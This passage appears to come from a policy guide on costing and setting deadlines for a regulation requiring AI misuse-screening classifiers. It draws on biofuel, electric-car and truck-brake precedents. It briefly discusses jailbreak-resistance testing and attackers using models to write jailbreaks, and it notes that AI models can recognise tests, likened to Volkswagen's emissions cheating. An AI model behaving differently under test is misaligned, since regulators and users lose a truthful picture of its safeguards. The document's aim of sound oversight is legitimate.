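The agency can accept the 25% and still question the total, because the developer has assumed that the classifier must read everything. Suppose a cheap first check reads all traffic and passes on only the suspicious part. The added cost, as a share of the $2 billion, is then

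first check + (share passed on × cost of second check)

If the first check adds 1% and sends 6% of the traffic to the 25% classifier, the total is 1% + (6% × 25%) = 2.5%, or $50 million. At these rates, this arrangement would cost as much as the developer's only if the first check sent 96% of all traffic to the classifier.

The agency can test the 1% against a market price. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists an open model made for this kind of screening at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If the developer answers 20 billion requests a year, and the first check reads 6,000 tokens and writes 100 for each, the check would cost $0.00048 per request, or $9.6 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the $2 billion, so 1% looks cautious. Testers would need to find out whether this model catches enough attacks. The agency also has to test the two checks together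 before it relies on the saving, because a request that the first check wrongly lets through never reaches the second.

The remaining items need assumptions too. In the central case:

- 40 people build and maintain the system, at $625,000 each.
- The next release is a week late, which costs $10 million in profit.
- Customers who bring in 0.5% of the developer's $5 billion revenue leave because of false positives. That is $25 million, of which $15 million would have been left after the cost of serving them.

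The low and high cases use figures that are optimistic or pessimistic but still believable:

| First-year cost to the developer | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check (0.1%, 1% or 5% of running costs) | $2m | $20m | $100m |
| Second check (4% of traffic at 25%, 6% at 25%, or 15% at 40%) | $20m | $30m | $120m |
| Engineering and staff (20, 40 or 80 people) | $10m | $25m | $60m |
| Postponed release (none, one week or six weeks) | $0 | $10m | $60m |
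| Profit lost through false positives (0.1%, 0.5% or 4% of revenue) | $3m | $15m | $120m |
| **Total** | **$35m** | **$100m** | **$460m** |

The agency's central estimate is a fifth of the developer's, but its high estimate is close to the developer's, so the agency shouldn't announce that the developer exaggerated fivefold. It can say that the cost would approach $500 million only if almost everything went badly.

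That is unlikely if the items are independent. A rough way to allow for this is to square the difference between the high and central figures for each item, add the squares and take the square root. With the two checks counted as one item, the differences are $170 million, $35 million, $50 million and $105 million, which combine to about $209 million. This lowers the high total from $460 million to about $310 million, and the same method raises the low total to about $65 million. The items may not be independent, though. A badly made first check could pass on too much traffic and also cause more false positives, so the agency should publish both ranges.

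### Which assumption matters most

To find out where better evidence would help most, the agency can change one assumption at a time and leave the rest at their central values:

| Assumption | Total at the low value | Total at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost through false positives | $88m | $205m |
| Cost of the first check | $82m | $180m |
| Length of the delay | $90m | $150m |
| Share of traffic passed on | $90m | $145m |
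| Engineering and staff | $85m | $135m |
| Cost of the second check | $100m | $118m |

False positives affect the total cost most, although the developer did not mention them in its letter. The cost of the second check, on which the developer based its whole objection, hardly matters once that check reads only a small part of the traffic. The agency should find out how customers react when the system blocks a harmless request, rather than waste money on a long argument about whether the true figure is 25% or 20%. It could, for instance, compare cancellations among customers who were blocked and similar customers who were not.

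The costs to society depend even more on false positives. If a user loses two minutes each time the system blocks a request by mistake, worth $2 at $60 an hour, then mistakenly blocking 0.1% of the 20 billion requests would cost users $40 million. The second check also delays 1.2 billion requests, and a delay of half a second each would cost users about $10 million. The table excludes profit that moves to rivals and any loss to users who have to wait for a new model.

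| First-year cost to society | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, engineering and staff | $32m | $75m | $280m |
| Harmless requests blocked (0.05% at 30 seconds, 0.1% at 2 minutes, or 1% at 5 minutes) | $5m | $40m | $1,000m |
| Waiting (0.1, 0.5 or 2 seconds for each request passed on) | $1m | $10m | $100m |
| **Total** | **$38m** | **$125m** | **$1,380m** |

In the high case, the rule costs society three times as much as it costs the developer, so the developer could afford a safeguard that wasted much of other people's time. The calculation probably overstates the cost to society, because software agents send many of the requests and no one is waiting for the answers. A developer can also send a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, so that the user still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. Still, a limit on the share of harmless requests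 blocked would do more to control the cost to society than any saving on computing.

### Errors that agencies make

Bottom-up estimates tend to omit items that nobody thought of, usually management time. Suppose 300 of the developer's employees spend 5% of their time on meetings, reports and complaints about the new system. That is equivalent to 15 full-time people, or about $9 million a year at the cost per person used above, and it would raise the central staff estimate by more than a third. None of the 300 would appear in a list of people working on the classifier. Fraas and colleagues describe such short-term adjustment costs as a common reason that estimates turn out too low.

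Some of a technique's costs are easy to overlook. A probe costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to train it and then retrain it for each new model. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long requests cost over ten times as much as training on short ones for similar results, so they designed a probe that didn't need long requests for training. Even if a developer has idle machines at night, a classifier that has to run during the busiest hours takes up machines that could have served paying customers. The cost of those hours is the profit from the customers turned away. Borrowing staff from other teams also has a cost, because their old work stops.

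An agency may also use list prices instead of actual costs. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, introduced in October, that shows how misleading this can be. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful. It has already processed and stored the conversation, so it only has to reread the stored version and write a few words. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Because the check runs after the answer, it helps catch misuse but doesn't block it.

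For the developer in the example, with 20 billion requests and 6,000 stored tokens for each, the rereading would cost $120 million a year at Fable 5's list price of $1 per million stored tokens. Anthropic cut that price to $0.25 with Fable 5.1, which reduces the estimate to $30 million. The cut doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's own costs fell, because a list price can include a profit margin or be set below cost to win customers. The agency should base its estimate on chip-time data wherever it can get them, and use list prices as a rough check.

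The opposite risk is trusting a detailed calculation too much. Fraas and colleagues name reliance on engineering models as one of the main reasons why predicted and actual costs differ. These models estimate the cost of the method the agency has in mind, but companies often choose another. In the example, the developer might find a cheaper method than two-stage screening, or might block every question about hacking and accept the lost sales. The agency can prepare by pricing at least two ways to comply, including the crudest one the rule would allow. The draft rule is flawed if the crude method is cheaper for the developer but far more expensive for its users.

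## Setting the level, the deadline and the exceptions

By this stage the agency knows how a safeguard performed in a test and roughly what it would cost. But the rule will apply a year or more later, perhaps to models that don't exist yet, so the agency also needs to forecast what will be feasible then. OSHA predicted well what industry could achieve with vinyl chloride, but other agencies have required fuels, batteries and brakes that were not ready.

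### Forecasting when a technique will be ready

NASA's scale of technology readiness levels is a common starting point. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed only the basic principle, through 6, where a prototype works in realistic conditions, to 9, where the finished system has worked in actual use. Anthropic's classifiers, which run in its products, are at 9. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood serious attacks but were small and were tested only on quiz questions, so filtering training data for a large open-weight model is perhaps at 5.

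A readiness level applies to a technique in a particular product. Antilock brakes, for example, had worked on aircraft and some cars before a US agency in effect required them on lorries, where they failed. The scale doesn't indicate how long a technique will take to reach the next level, and a safeguard can suddenly drop several levels if somebody publishes a new attack.

Cost curves add a sense of speed. In many industries the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time production doubles:

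cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − percentage fall)ⁿ

*Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000) gave California's air regulator figures of this kind. It estimated that nickel-metal hydride batteries would cost at least $350 per kilowatt-hour if factories made 10,000 packs a year, $300 at 20,000 packs and $225 to $250 at 100,000. Beyond 20,000 packs, the cost falls by about 10% each time production doubles. At that rate, factories would have had to make more than two million packs a year to get below $150, the American carmakers' battery consortium's target, while California's rule called for 10,000 to 20,000.

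A curve like this is less reliable for AI safeguards. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell because engineers redesigned the system, and a curve can't predict when the next redesign will happen. An agency should use a curve only where it has several data points from more than one developer, and it should check whether the forecast depends on sales that would happen only if the rule were adopted.

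When data are scarce, the agency can ask experts for forecasts, but it should use a structured process. Each expert first works alone on questions whose answers the agency already knows, such as how long earlier safeguards took to reach customers, and gives ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges contain it only half the time, the agency gives that person's forecasts less weight or widens their ranges. The experts then forecast the technique in question, explain their differences to one another and revise their answers in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.

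It helps to ask for a separate probability and duration for each unsolved step. Suppose a safeguard needs four more steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success by the deadline. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. For an 80% chance overall, each step would need a chance of about 95%.

The steps may not be independent. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed ranges from 20%, if no two failures ever coincide, to 80%, if one underlying problem would cause every step to fail. The experts should therefore say what the steps have in common, such as the same small team or the same scarce chips. An agency could give plausible reasons for each step, as the D.C. Circuit required for diesel soot traps, and still be more likely than not to miss its date.

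### Fuel that nobody made

In 2007 Congress ordered American fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from grasses and farm waste. Nobody was making it on a commercial scale at the time. Congress therefore told the EPA to forecast each year's production and to lower the quota if the forecast fell short. The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) sets out the results for the first years, in millions of gallons:

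| Year | Quota in the statute | Energy Information Administration's forecast | EPA's forecast | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | Not in the ruling |

The statute counts gallons by energy content, so its column isn't exactly comparable with the others, but the difference is small compared with the gaps between the columns.

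The EPA had said that it was weighing the uncertainty against its aim of promoting growth in the industry. The judges rejected the 2012 forecast, holding that the EPA "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". They distinguished the case from the diesel one because the EPA was putting pressure on refiners, who had to buy the fuel or pay, when only the biofuel producers could make it.

When the EPA issued the forecast in January 2012, it knew that actual production had been zero for both of its previous forecasts. It could also have used the more cautious method of the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, which assumed that a new plant would run at 25% of capacity in its first year. The EPA instead relied on start-up dates from the plants' owners. The statistics office's forecast was also wrong, and because both bodies got information from the same producers,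 it was not much of a check on the EPA's.

The shortfall persisted. EPA (2021) reports that the agency had lowered the cellulosic quota every year since 2010, and names three producers whose plans failed: Cello Energy, Range Fuels and KiOR. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2025) lists limited technical progress and the time the EPA took to approve new fuels among the reasons the wider programme missed its targets. An agency that has to approve a safeguard before developers can use it should include its own approval time in the list of steps.

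The statute's quota for cellulosic fuel in 2022 was 16 billion gallons. According to the EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), suppliers had only 1.21 billion credits' worth of it in 2025, so the agency cut that year's quota from 1.38 billion. Most of the fuel that now counts is gas from sources such as landfills, rather than the grass-based ethanol that Congress had in mind.

An AI rule could repeat the mistake of pressuring the wrong organizations. If a law fined hospitals and banks for using chatbots that lacked a certain safeguard, most of them would be unable to invent it. The duty should fall on the companies that can develop the safeguard.

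### California's electric cars

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board required the seven largest carmakers to sell cars with no exhaust emissions. These cars had to make up 2% of each company's sales from the 1998 model year, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Only battery cars could qualify, and the Board knew the technology was at an early stage, so it ordered a review every two years.

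In 1995 the California Air Resources Board asked four specialists whether the batteries would be ready. *ARB Convenes Independent Panel to Evaluate Battery Technology* lists one of them as Fritz Kalhammer of the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity companies' research body. Those companies stood to sell more power if electric cars succeeded, so Kalhammer had a reason to give the opposite answer, which makes the panel's unwelcome one more believable.

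The panel reported in December 1995, after meeting or hearing from 20 battery companies. The California Air Resources Board's *1998 Zero-Emission Vehicle Biennial Program Review* (1998) summarises the panel's findings. Improved versions of older batteries would be ready for 1998, but carmakers did not believe they could sell enough cars with them. Cars with advanced batteries could arrive in 2000 or 2001 in a "complete success scenario". Battery makers would build large factories only after carmakers had promised to buy, and construction would then take two years.

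In March 1996 the Board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road as a demonstration and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide three years before federal law could have required them. The EPRI Journal's *Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (1996) argued that this was less of a setback than the headlines suggested, but acknowledged that the 2% quota would have meant at least 20,000 electric cars in 1998. By June 2000 carmakers had deployed just over 1,400 of the advanced-battery cars.

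The 2000 panel, which Kalhammer chaired, found that cost had become the main obstacle. Nickel-metal hydride batteries worked well but would cost $9,500 to $13,000 per car at the volumes the rule required, and would give a typical car a range of 75 to 100 miles. Anderman and colleagues thought costs were unlikely to fall much further for six to eight years. In later amendments the Board let carmakers meet most of the 10% with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Battery cars did not exceed 10% of California's new car sales until the early 2020s, almost 20 years late.

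In 1990 the Board could have worked backwards from its deadline, even though it could not have known what batteries would cost in 2003. A factory takes two years to build, carmakers won't order batteries until they have tested them in cars, and nobody had a suitable battery to test. That left very little of the eight years for inventing one. In August 1995 Congress's auditors at the GAO found that nobody had yet demonstrated the feasibility of a battery that would let electric cars compete fully with petrol ones. Even so, the Board's staff still expected nickel-metal hydride batteries to cost $250 per kilowatt-hour in 2003, while the 2000 panel's figures for the required volumes were $300 to $350 for the modules alone.

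The 1995 panel concluded that the quota had substantially accelerated battery research, and the 2000 panel credited that research with helping hybrid cars. A requirement set too early may still be worthwhile if the agency can withdraw it easily and nobody has come to depend on it.

### Brakes that failed on the road

The truck brake case is more worrying because the agency's rule may have made roads more dangerous. In June 1970 the forerunner of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring heavy trucks to stop from 60 miles an hour within 217 feet, without leaving their lane or locking their wheels for more than a moment. Manufacturers said they would need stronger front brakes and a small computer on each axle to prevent locking. NHTSA replied that its standard required no particular device.

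It then relaxed the stopping distance to 245 feet, then 258 and finally 293, about a third longer than it had first proposed. It also moved the starting date from January 1972 to March 1975. From early 1974 it kept receiving complaints that antilock devices were failing. When they failed, the stronger front brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife. One haulage company checked its new trailers and found that 65% of the devices did not work properly. General Motors found 59% out of action in its own check. Greyhound disconnected the devices on its new buses.

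In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit struck down the limits on stopping distance from 60 miles an hour for trucks and trailers. The judges accepted that trucks needed better brakes and that some already met the limit easily, but they objected that NHTSA had done almost no testing of the new systems in use. It had relied on manufacturers' assurances, the absence of accident reports and tests of three vehicles. Some surveys had found high failure rates, and although these were also small, the judges thought they obliged the agency to investigate further.

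NHTSA could have run a trial with a few hundred trucks in ordinary service before March 1975. Failures appeared with use, so short track tests were unlikely to reveal them. Drivers and fleet managers didn't always report faults, and some disconnected the warning light, so a lack of complaints didn't show that the equipment was working.

The technology did mature, and in March 1995, 20 years after the original standard took effect, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (1995) required antilock systems on medium and heavy vehicles, following an act of Congress.

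AI safeguards could fail in the same two ways. Business customers may switch off a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests, as the bus company did with its brakes. And a developer may release a more dangerous model because it trusts the classifier, as the new trucks had stronger front brakes because the computer was supposed to control them. If the classifier then fails, the public is worse off than it was with the older model.

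### Why a finding needs an expiry date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic improvements reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability about sixfold a year, or about 15-fold over 18 months. At that rate, a screening model that adds 25% to the cost of each answer today would add under 2% in 18 months, if nothing else changed.

But the 25% is the cost of screening relative to the cost of the chatbot's answers, so it stays the same if both become cheaper at the same rate. The developer will probably use some of the saving to run a larger chatbot. The percentage falls only if the safeguard itself improves, for example by screening in two stages.

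Attackers benefit from the same progress. They can run capable models cheaply to write and test thousands of jailbreaks, and a stronger model may get past a safeguard that human attackers could not. The model being safeguarded also becomes more dangerous, so an error rate that was tolerable last year may now be too high.

If there is a 5% chance each month that some development overturns a test result, the result has a 74% chance of still being right after six months and a 54% chance after a year. The true rate is unknown, but it is probably higher for findings about resistance to attack than for findings about cost. An agency might therefore let findings about resistance expire after six months and findings about cost after twelve, or earlier if a developer releases a much stronger model.

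When a finding expires, the agency should have to repeat the test. The rule should stay in force in the meantime so that a developer can't escape it by delaying the new test.

### Limiting the damage of a wrong estimate

Agencies have several ways to make a mistake less costly, and companies have found ways to exploit most of them.

**Phased levels** start with what the best firms can do now and rise on fixed dates. They give the agency time to notice if a later step is infeasible. But companies may comply with the easy steps and then lobby against the hard one instead of preparing for it. In 1998 all the carmakers were still vague about how they would meet California's 10% quota, and some did not want to design new cars until advanced batteries were widely available. An agency can ask for evidence of preparation at each phase, such as a working prototype a year before the deadline.

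**Waivers** excuse a company that has tried and failed. The company should have to prove its effort with dated records of experiments, staff and computing. The waiver should have a fixed end date, and the company should use a cruder safeguard until then. The biofuel programme shows the risk of granting waivers too freely. It exempts small refineries that would suffer disproportionate hardship, and some of them began buying fewer credits because they expected an exemption. The EPA decided 175 petitions in August 2025 and another 16 that November. It then added 70% of the volumes it had excused for 2023 to 2025 to the requirements for 2026 and 2027, so other companies have to make up most of the difference. With AI, the burden would fall on the public, because attackers could switch to the exempt model.

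Vague wording can also lead to lawsuits. The EPA may lower its fuel quotas if there is "inadequate domestic supply". It used this power once, for 2016, and lost in court because it had counted weak demand as a shortage of supply.

**Fees** let a company pay instead of complying. When the EPA lowers the cellulosic quota, refiners can buy credits from the government in place of the fuel, which caps their costs. The statute sets the credit price at the higher of 25 cents a gallon or the amount by which $3 exceeds the wholesale price of petrol, with the 25 cents and the $3 both adjusted for inflation. A fee works well for a pollutant that does a little harm with each ton. It suits AI safeguards much less, because the money would not undo a successful attack, and a rich developer would pay $20 million a year to avoid a $100 million safeguard. A fee makes more sense for lesser duties, such as filing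 reports on time.

**Scheduled reviews** allowed California to correct its mistake two years before the first quota applied. They work best when the agency decides in advance which questions and evidence each review will cover, because a review also gives people a chance to reopen the whole rule. Reviewing too often leaves companies unsure what to build. The EPA set its latest fuel volumes for two years instead of three because longer forecasts were more likely to need correction, and it warned that changing quotas retroactively also creates uncertainty.

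*(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, a post on the law blog Legal Planet, suggests writing the adjustment into the rule, with an escape clause if costs turn out very high and automatic tightening if they turn out low. The escape clause is fairly safe if the agency measures the costs itself. Automatic tightening gives companies a reason to hide cheap methods, which is the ratchet effect again.

**Performance targets** state the result and leave the method open. The EPA expected its limit on mercury from coal power stations to cost $9.6 billion a year, according to Legal Planet. Independent estimates later put the cost at about $2 billion or less, partly because many plants complied without the expensive equipment in the EPA's model. However, a target can require a particular device without naming it, as NHTSA's stopping distances did. Companies can also build a product to pass the test instead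 of meeting the target. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust only during them. AI models can already recognise some tests, so the agency should also check the safeguard on live traffic.

### A model finding

The developer in the costing example says that screening would add 25% to its running costs of $2 billion a year. It also says that the work would take 18 months. The test results and durations below are invented, while the costs were worked out earlier.

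The agency has built a two-stage screen on an open model. The screen caught 970 of 1,000 harmful requests from a secret set and blocked 60 of 100,000 harmless ones. Skilled testers attacked it for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which supports the earlier calculation that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average. A sensible requirement is slightly less strict than each of these results, because the developer's model and traffic will differ from the agency's.

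To set the date, the agency's engineers list what the developer still has to do:

1. Adapt the first check to its own model, which should take two months.
2. Train the second check, which should take three.
3. Run both silently on live requests for two months to find errors.
4. Switch them on product by product over two more months.

The plan takes nine months if nothing goes wrong. The engineers give each step an 80% chance of taking the planned time and a 20% chance of taking twice as long.

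| Time allowed | Chance of finishing if delays are independent | Chance of finishing if one problem delays every step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 41% | 80% |
| 12 months | 82% | 80% |
| 14 months | 97% | 80% |
| 18 months | 100% | 100% |

The developer's 18 months is what the work would take if every step overran. The chance of finishing within 12 months is about 80%, whether or not the delays are independent. Allowing 14 months would raise that chance only if they were independent. The engineers think there is a 10% chance the screen would never reach the required level on the developer's model. That lowers the chance of success to about 74% within 12 months (0.9 × 0.82) and to 90% within 18 months.

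The agency can check its cost estimate against the historical record. Based on that record, a rough first guess is half the developer's figure, or $250 million, which is well above the agency's central estimate of $100 million but within its range. The agency can keep its central estimate, but the record is a reason not to lower the top of the range.

The written finding could then read as follows:

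| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Level | On hosted chatbots, the screen must catch at least 95% of harmful requests in the agency's secret set and block at most 0.1% of harmless requests. Skilled testers must need at least 300 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. |
| Date | Twelve months from publication. A developer that proves its effort may have up to six more, and must block a wider range of requests until it is ready. |
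| Cost to this developer | About $100 million in the first year, probably between $65 million and $310 million. If several things go wrong together, it could reach $460 million. |
| Confidence | We think the developer has about a 74% chance of reaching the level in 12 months and a 90% chance in 18. |
| Main weakness | We tested our own prototype on an open model, not on the developer's product. |
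| Evidence that would change the finding | A test on the developer's machines in which the first check passes on more than 20% of traffic; a published attack that defeats two-stage screens in general; or evidence that false positives would drive away customers who bring in more than 4% of revenue. |
| Expiry | Six months for the resistance result and twelve for the cost, or sooner if the developer releases a much more capable model. |

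The first expiry date falls halfway to the deadline, so the agency will have new test results while it can still change the level. Even the developer's own cost estimate is a tenth of its revenue, so whether the developer could afford it depends on its profits. The finding applies only to this developer, and a smaller firm would need its own estimate.

The agency must also decide how it will test compliance. General Motors reported that similar trucks could differ by 20% in stopping distance, so manufacturers had to build every truck to stop well within the limit in NHTSA's rule. The Ninth Circuit also found fault with the rule's road test, which depended on a measure of grip defined using a tyre that nobody made any more. An AI rule would have the same problem if its official test relied on an attack tool that its maker later withdrew.

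If testers spent 900 hours without finding a jailbreak, that would show with 95% confidence that a safeguard meets a 300-hour average. But if the agency required this result, a safeguard that really averaged 333 hours would pass only about 7% of the time, and the developer could fairly complain that the test was far stricter than the level. The agency could instead fail a safeguard only if testers find four or more different universal jailbreaks in 300 hours. A safeguard that just meets the level would fail about 2% of the time, and one that testers can break every 30 hours would fail about 99% of the time. But a mediocre safeguard, which takes 100 hours to break, would pass about 65% of the time. Longer tests would catch more of these mediocre safeguards but would cost more.

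### Review, publication and measurement afterwards

Outside reviewers should see the finding before the agency decides on the rule, while the finding is still easy to change. They need the test records as well as the summary, and at least one should have the task of arguing that the agency is wrong. The developer should be able to correct facts but not approve conclusions. Such a review would probably have caught the problem with the EPA's start-up dates, since anyone who compared the previous forecasts with production would have asked about them.

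California's 2000 battery panel is a good precedent for publishing findings without revealing confidential information. Nearly all the companies it consulted gave it confidential technical and business information, which it used to form its judgment. The panel asked most of the companies to check its findings for accuracy and published a report that contained only unrestricted material. Readers could see its cost estimates and reasons but could not check every figure.

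For the screening rule, the agency could publish the cost of each item as a range. There are so few leading developers that a company can use an average and its own figure to infer a rival's. The agency should withhold the secret test set, the developer's traffic data and successful attack prompts. A reviewer with access to everything should publicly confirm that the withheld material does not change the conclusion.

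The agency should plan the later study of costs along with the rule, so that the study can begin before every customer has the screen. The agency could have the developer first switch the screen on for a random tenth of its customers and compare them with the rest, which is impossible once everyone has it. If 3.0% of the customers with the screen leave within three months and 2.6% of the others do, the screen has probably caused about 0.4% of those customers to leave, provided both groups are large enough to rule out chance.

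Fraas and colleagues advise analysing the phase-in period, when costs may differ from those in later years. The agency could measure before the rule applies and again 3, 12 and 24 months afterwards. People who did not make the original forecast should take the measurements, compare them with the developer's 25% and 18 months and with the agency's own figures, and publish how far out each was.
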